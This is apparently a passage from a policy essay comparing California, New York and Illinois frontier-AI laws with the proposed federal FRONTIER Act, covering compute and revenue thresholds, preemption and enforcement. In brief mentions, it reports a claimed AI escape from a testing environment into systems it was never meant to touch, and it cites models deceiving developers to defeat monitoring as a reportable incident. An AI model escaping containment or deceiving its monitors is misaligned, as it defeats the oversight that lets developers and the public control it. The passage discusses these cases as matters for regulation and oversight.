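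The revenue threshold leaves out a different group, laboratories with billions of dollars from investors but few customers. They owe only the lighter duties, however powerful their models. A company with high revenue can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates. But an affiliate is a company under common control, so a firm could finance an independent laboratory, take a large minority stake and a licence to its models, and keep its own revenue out of the calculation. Life insurers used captive reinsurers in a similar way, though they owned the reinsurers outright.

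The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would create a federal version of these laws, keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the revenue test with one based on both revenue and spending. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The table applies both tests to four imaginary companies.

| Developer | Under the three state laws | Under the FRONTIER Act |
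|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 model, $200 million revenue last year, $2 billion AI spending in three years | Lighter duties | Full duties of a large developer |
| 5 × 10^26 model, no revenue, $3 billion AI spending in three years | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26 model, $800 million revenue last year from other business, $400 million AI spending in three years | Full duties of a large developer | Lighter duties |
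| 8 × 10^25 model, $20 billion revenue last year, $15 billion AI spending in three years | Not covered | Not covered |

The federal test is better aimed, because a company's spending on AI indicates more about its models than its revenue from other products does. But the test still misses laboratories with no revenue. The bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, also counts a parent company's money only if the parent controls the laboratory "through an intermediary", so a company that owned its laboratory directly could argue that the two are not affiliates. This is presumably a drafting mistake, and it would be easy to fix.

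The bill's method of updating the thresholds is a more serious problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years and set them to cover the dangerous models, taking more efficient training into account. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

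A developer can use a model internally before selling access to it, including to build the next model. California's law covers this stage, but less fully than it covers a release. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only internally needs no public report of its own.

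Smaller developers have almost no duties at this stage. Suppose a laboratory with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. The laboratory needs no framework and sends no summaries. California would hear about the model only if an incident met the law's definition.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would also require a summary every three months, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. For "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, government-licensed outside organisations would assess internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, they would report on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do.

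### California's first year

Only California's law is in force so far, so the record covers eleven months in one state, and much of it is confidential. Incident reports and the summaries on internal models are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027. Anyone can read the frameworks, but outsiders can't tell how many incident reports the office has received.

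The frameworks show how companies adapt once a state can fine them for breaking a promise. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a separate voluntary document. California can penalise the company for departing from the framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce, although the law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives companies an incentive to keep promises out of their frameworks. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells state attorneys general.

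In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

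OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous and then chose the reading under which it had complied, though it may be right about what it meant. Employers in New York City similarly decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them. But anyone can read OpenAI's framework, so a watchdog could at least accuse the company of breaking it. The FRONTIER Act would leave companies less freedom to write and interpret their own rules by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

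California's definition of an incident has also proved narrow. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was "never supposed to touch" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

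In California, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the incident is reportable only on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen model weights, restoring the early warning that California's legislators gave up in 2025. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a model that got out of a test and was easy to shut down had never been out of control.

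### The executive order and the FTC

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On December 11 of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursues a similar aim through existing executive powers. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband money left over after building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

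The order can't displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court, and the order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt it. The first argument is difficult after the pork case unless the law favours local firms or its costs are very large. When the Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado, it relied on equal protection instead, which offers no obvious argument against a law on safety frameworks.

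Free speech might be a better argument against the frontier laws, since they compel companies to publish things. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. A framework on biological weapons is closer to an ordinary factual disclosure about a product than those reports are, and developers who already published such frameworks voluntarily would struggle to show that the requirement harms them. Still, a company might object to having to state an opinion about how dangerous its model is.

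The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement on when state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the agency proposed one in July 2026. The theory is that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful output is requiring the developer to deceive its customers. It has little to do with the frontier laws, which don't regulate the content of a model's output. It fit Colorado's 2024 act better, but the state had already replaced that act. A policy statement also lacks the force of a statute or regulation, so a court could disagree with it.

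Political pressure may have achieved more than these legal theories. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter. The White House called the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on this subject did not end his career, even in a Republican state.

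### The ceiling in the House bill

Only Congress can clearly displace the state laws, and to do so its members must agree on what should replace them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that would preempt state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In June 2026 they published a draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

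State legislators objected quickly. According to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 asking Congress to drop the provision. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

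Seven weeks after the draft, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the draft's frontier rules and narrows its preemption. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft and now supported the bill. Under section 9 a state may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them;
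- audits and other outside assessments related to those risks;
- reporting of safety and security incidents.

States would keep their authority over companies that merely use AI, over the protection of children and over their own purchasing. They could also apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. The rules on hiring, housing and insurance described in earlier sections would therefore survive. The clause would preempt the main requirements of the frontier laws, because its three subjects are frameworks, audits and incident reports. It has no end date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit.

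The wording leaves unclear whether the ban covers state obligations already in force. California could argue that its obligations are not "new" because they have been in force since January 2026. A developer would reply that "new" means additional to the federal rules, and that the ban on *enforcing* state laws must be aimed at laws that already exist. The developer probably has the stronger argument, but a court would have to decide.

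It is also unclear whether states could still regulate companies that fall below the thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* describes the preemption as limited to issues that the federal framework addresses. That is accurate about the subjects covered, but the clause protects every AI developer, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If Illinois wanted the maker of a specialised biology model, trained with 10^24 operations, to report any theft of its weights, section 9 would apparently prevent it from requiring this, even though federal law would not require such a report either. Illinois would have a better case on disclosure and audits, because the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from frontier models, and a small model arguably can't pose one.

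Oddly, the clause would apparently also leave a state free to ban the release of dangerous models, which no state has done, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would argue that a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, which accepts a catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Even so, section 9 displaces the modest laws that states have passed much more clearly than it would displace a severe one such as a ban.

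The preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the government would have until late August to set up its system for incident reports, and frameworks would be due by March 1, 2028. Until then, states could not enforce their own rules on frameworks, and no federal rule would have replaced them. Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin.

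### Trahan's floor

On November 19, 2026, after Democrats won control of the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The revision would replace section 9's ban with what her office calls "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. She has not released the full text, so the table only estimates what each version would do.

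| State rule | July text (ceiling) | November outline (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15 days to report an incident | Displaced | Displaced or pointless, since the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Displaced | Survives where it goes beyond the federal audit |
| New York's registration of large developers | Probably displaced | May survive, but mostly repeats a federal registration |
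| California's protection for whistleblowers | Probably survives, as none of the three subjects | Survives |
| A stricter rule that a state passes in 2028 | Displaced if within the three subjects | Survives |

The last row matters most because the federal bill already includes most of what the three states require. The July bill would stop states from improving on those requirements, whereas the floor would let them keep adding to one another's laws, as New York did with California's and Illinois did with New York's.

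Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. California's incident rule has a longer deadline than the federal one, and a state could write a law that is stricter on one point and looser on another. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, a developer must follow the stricter clause on each point. If they compare whole statutes, a state could lose a strong provision because the rest of its law is weak. One sentence in the final text could specify which comparison applies.

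A floor would also change who controls enforcement. The July bill lets state attorneys general ask to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal act. Trahan's office defended this in June as a single standard with several enforcers, so that Washington isn't a "single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). But if the U.S. Attorney General sues over the same violation, a court must put the state's case on hold, and the case resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding resolution on the merits.

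If a developer left out a required framework for 100 days, California's attorney general could seek up to $100 million under the bill, which counts each day as a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. But an administration friendly to the company could file its own suit and agree to a $2 million judgment, which would probably end California's case. If the federal law were only a floor, California could also sue under its own statute if a surviving provision applied, and the federal bill's hold would not clearly apply to that suit. California could collect much less that way, however, because its statute's maximum is $1 million per violation.

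### When a state accepts the federal rule

California's law already has a way to avoid duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as having met the state's reporting rule. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California.

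This reverses the approach of E-SIGN, in which Congress let states replace a federal rule by enacting the uniform act. Here the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and it can withdraw the designation later. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates California's law, so the state's attorney general can still sue. If the FRONTIER Act passed as a floor for state laws, its 72-hour deadline and broader definition of an incident would seem to qualify easily. The developer would file one report with the federal government, and California could opt in to get a copy.

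The clause covers only incident reports. California has no similar arrangement for frameworks or for the public reports on new models, so a developer would have to meet both governments' requirements. That might take little work if the federal requirements are stricter, since one document could satisfy both. A legislature that wanted to keep its authority without multiplying paperwork could extend the clause to frameworks, using California's existing text as a model.

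### One national rule or several

The case for a single rule usually starts with cost. The trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, of which the frontier laws are a tiny part. California's was the only one of the three frontier laws that a governor had signed when CCIA published its estimate. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the other laws in place, along with whatever burden they impose.

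For frontier models, the better argument for a national rule is that the federal government could do more than the states. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison. None of the three states has this power, and a state would find it awkward to use, because a model suspended in Illinois would still be running in Ohio. The federal government also has intelligence agencies that can tell it which weapons risks are real.

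LawAI adds that the government has already acted against a developer, using legal powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI and that gave the company no due process. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure, with a hearing and review by a court. Developers might value that protection more than relief from state laws.

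Congress could create the emergency power and license the outside assessors without setting a ceiling on state law, so Illinois could keep its audits. The case for displacing state law therefore depends on extra state rules doing harm, and there is little evidence of that for the frontier laws. The three laws overlap so much that a company can meet most of their requirements by following the strictest version of each rule. The sponsors' warning about a "patchwork" fits hiring and privacy law much better than frontier AI law, though it could become true here if a dozen more states passed laws and each changed the definitions.

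State legislators can point out that Congress has passed no frontier law and that the House moved slowly even on narrower AI subjects. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would be more likely to start from the party's own framework than from Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

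The federal bill is evidence for leaving states some room to make their own rules. It uses California's measure of catastrophe, its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its rules for independent auditors match those of Illinois, often in nearly the same words. It also improves on the state laws in places. For example, it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers, so it might cover the criminal in section 9 who approved each of his agent's commands. CSIS describes the states as laboratories whose experiments could serve as a model for Congress. If Congress had imposed a ceiling on state rules in 2025, it would have had no Illinois audit requirement to copy in 2026.

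Only a few states have enough influence to regulate frontier AI effectively, which weakens the case for state authority. Wyoming could pass an excellent frontier law and gain little, because it has few customers and few lawyers to enforce it. In practice, state authority over frontier AI has meant California's choices, with amendments by two other large states, and people in the other 47 had no vote on them. A federal floor would give those people a say in the minimum standards. Companies would still have to follow stricter rules from California, but they could no longer complain that Congress had never considered the subject.
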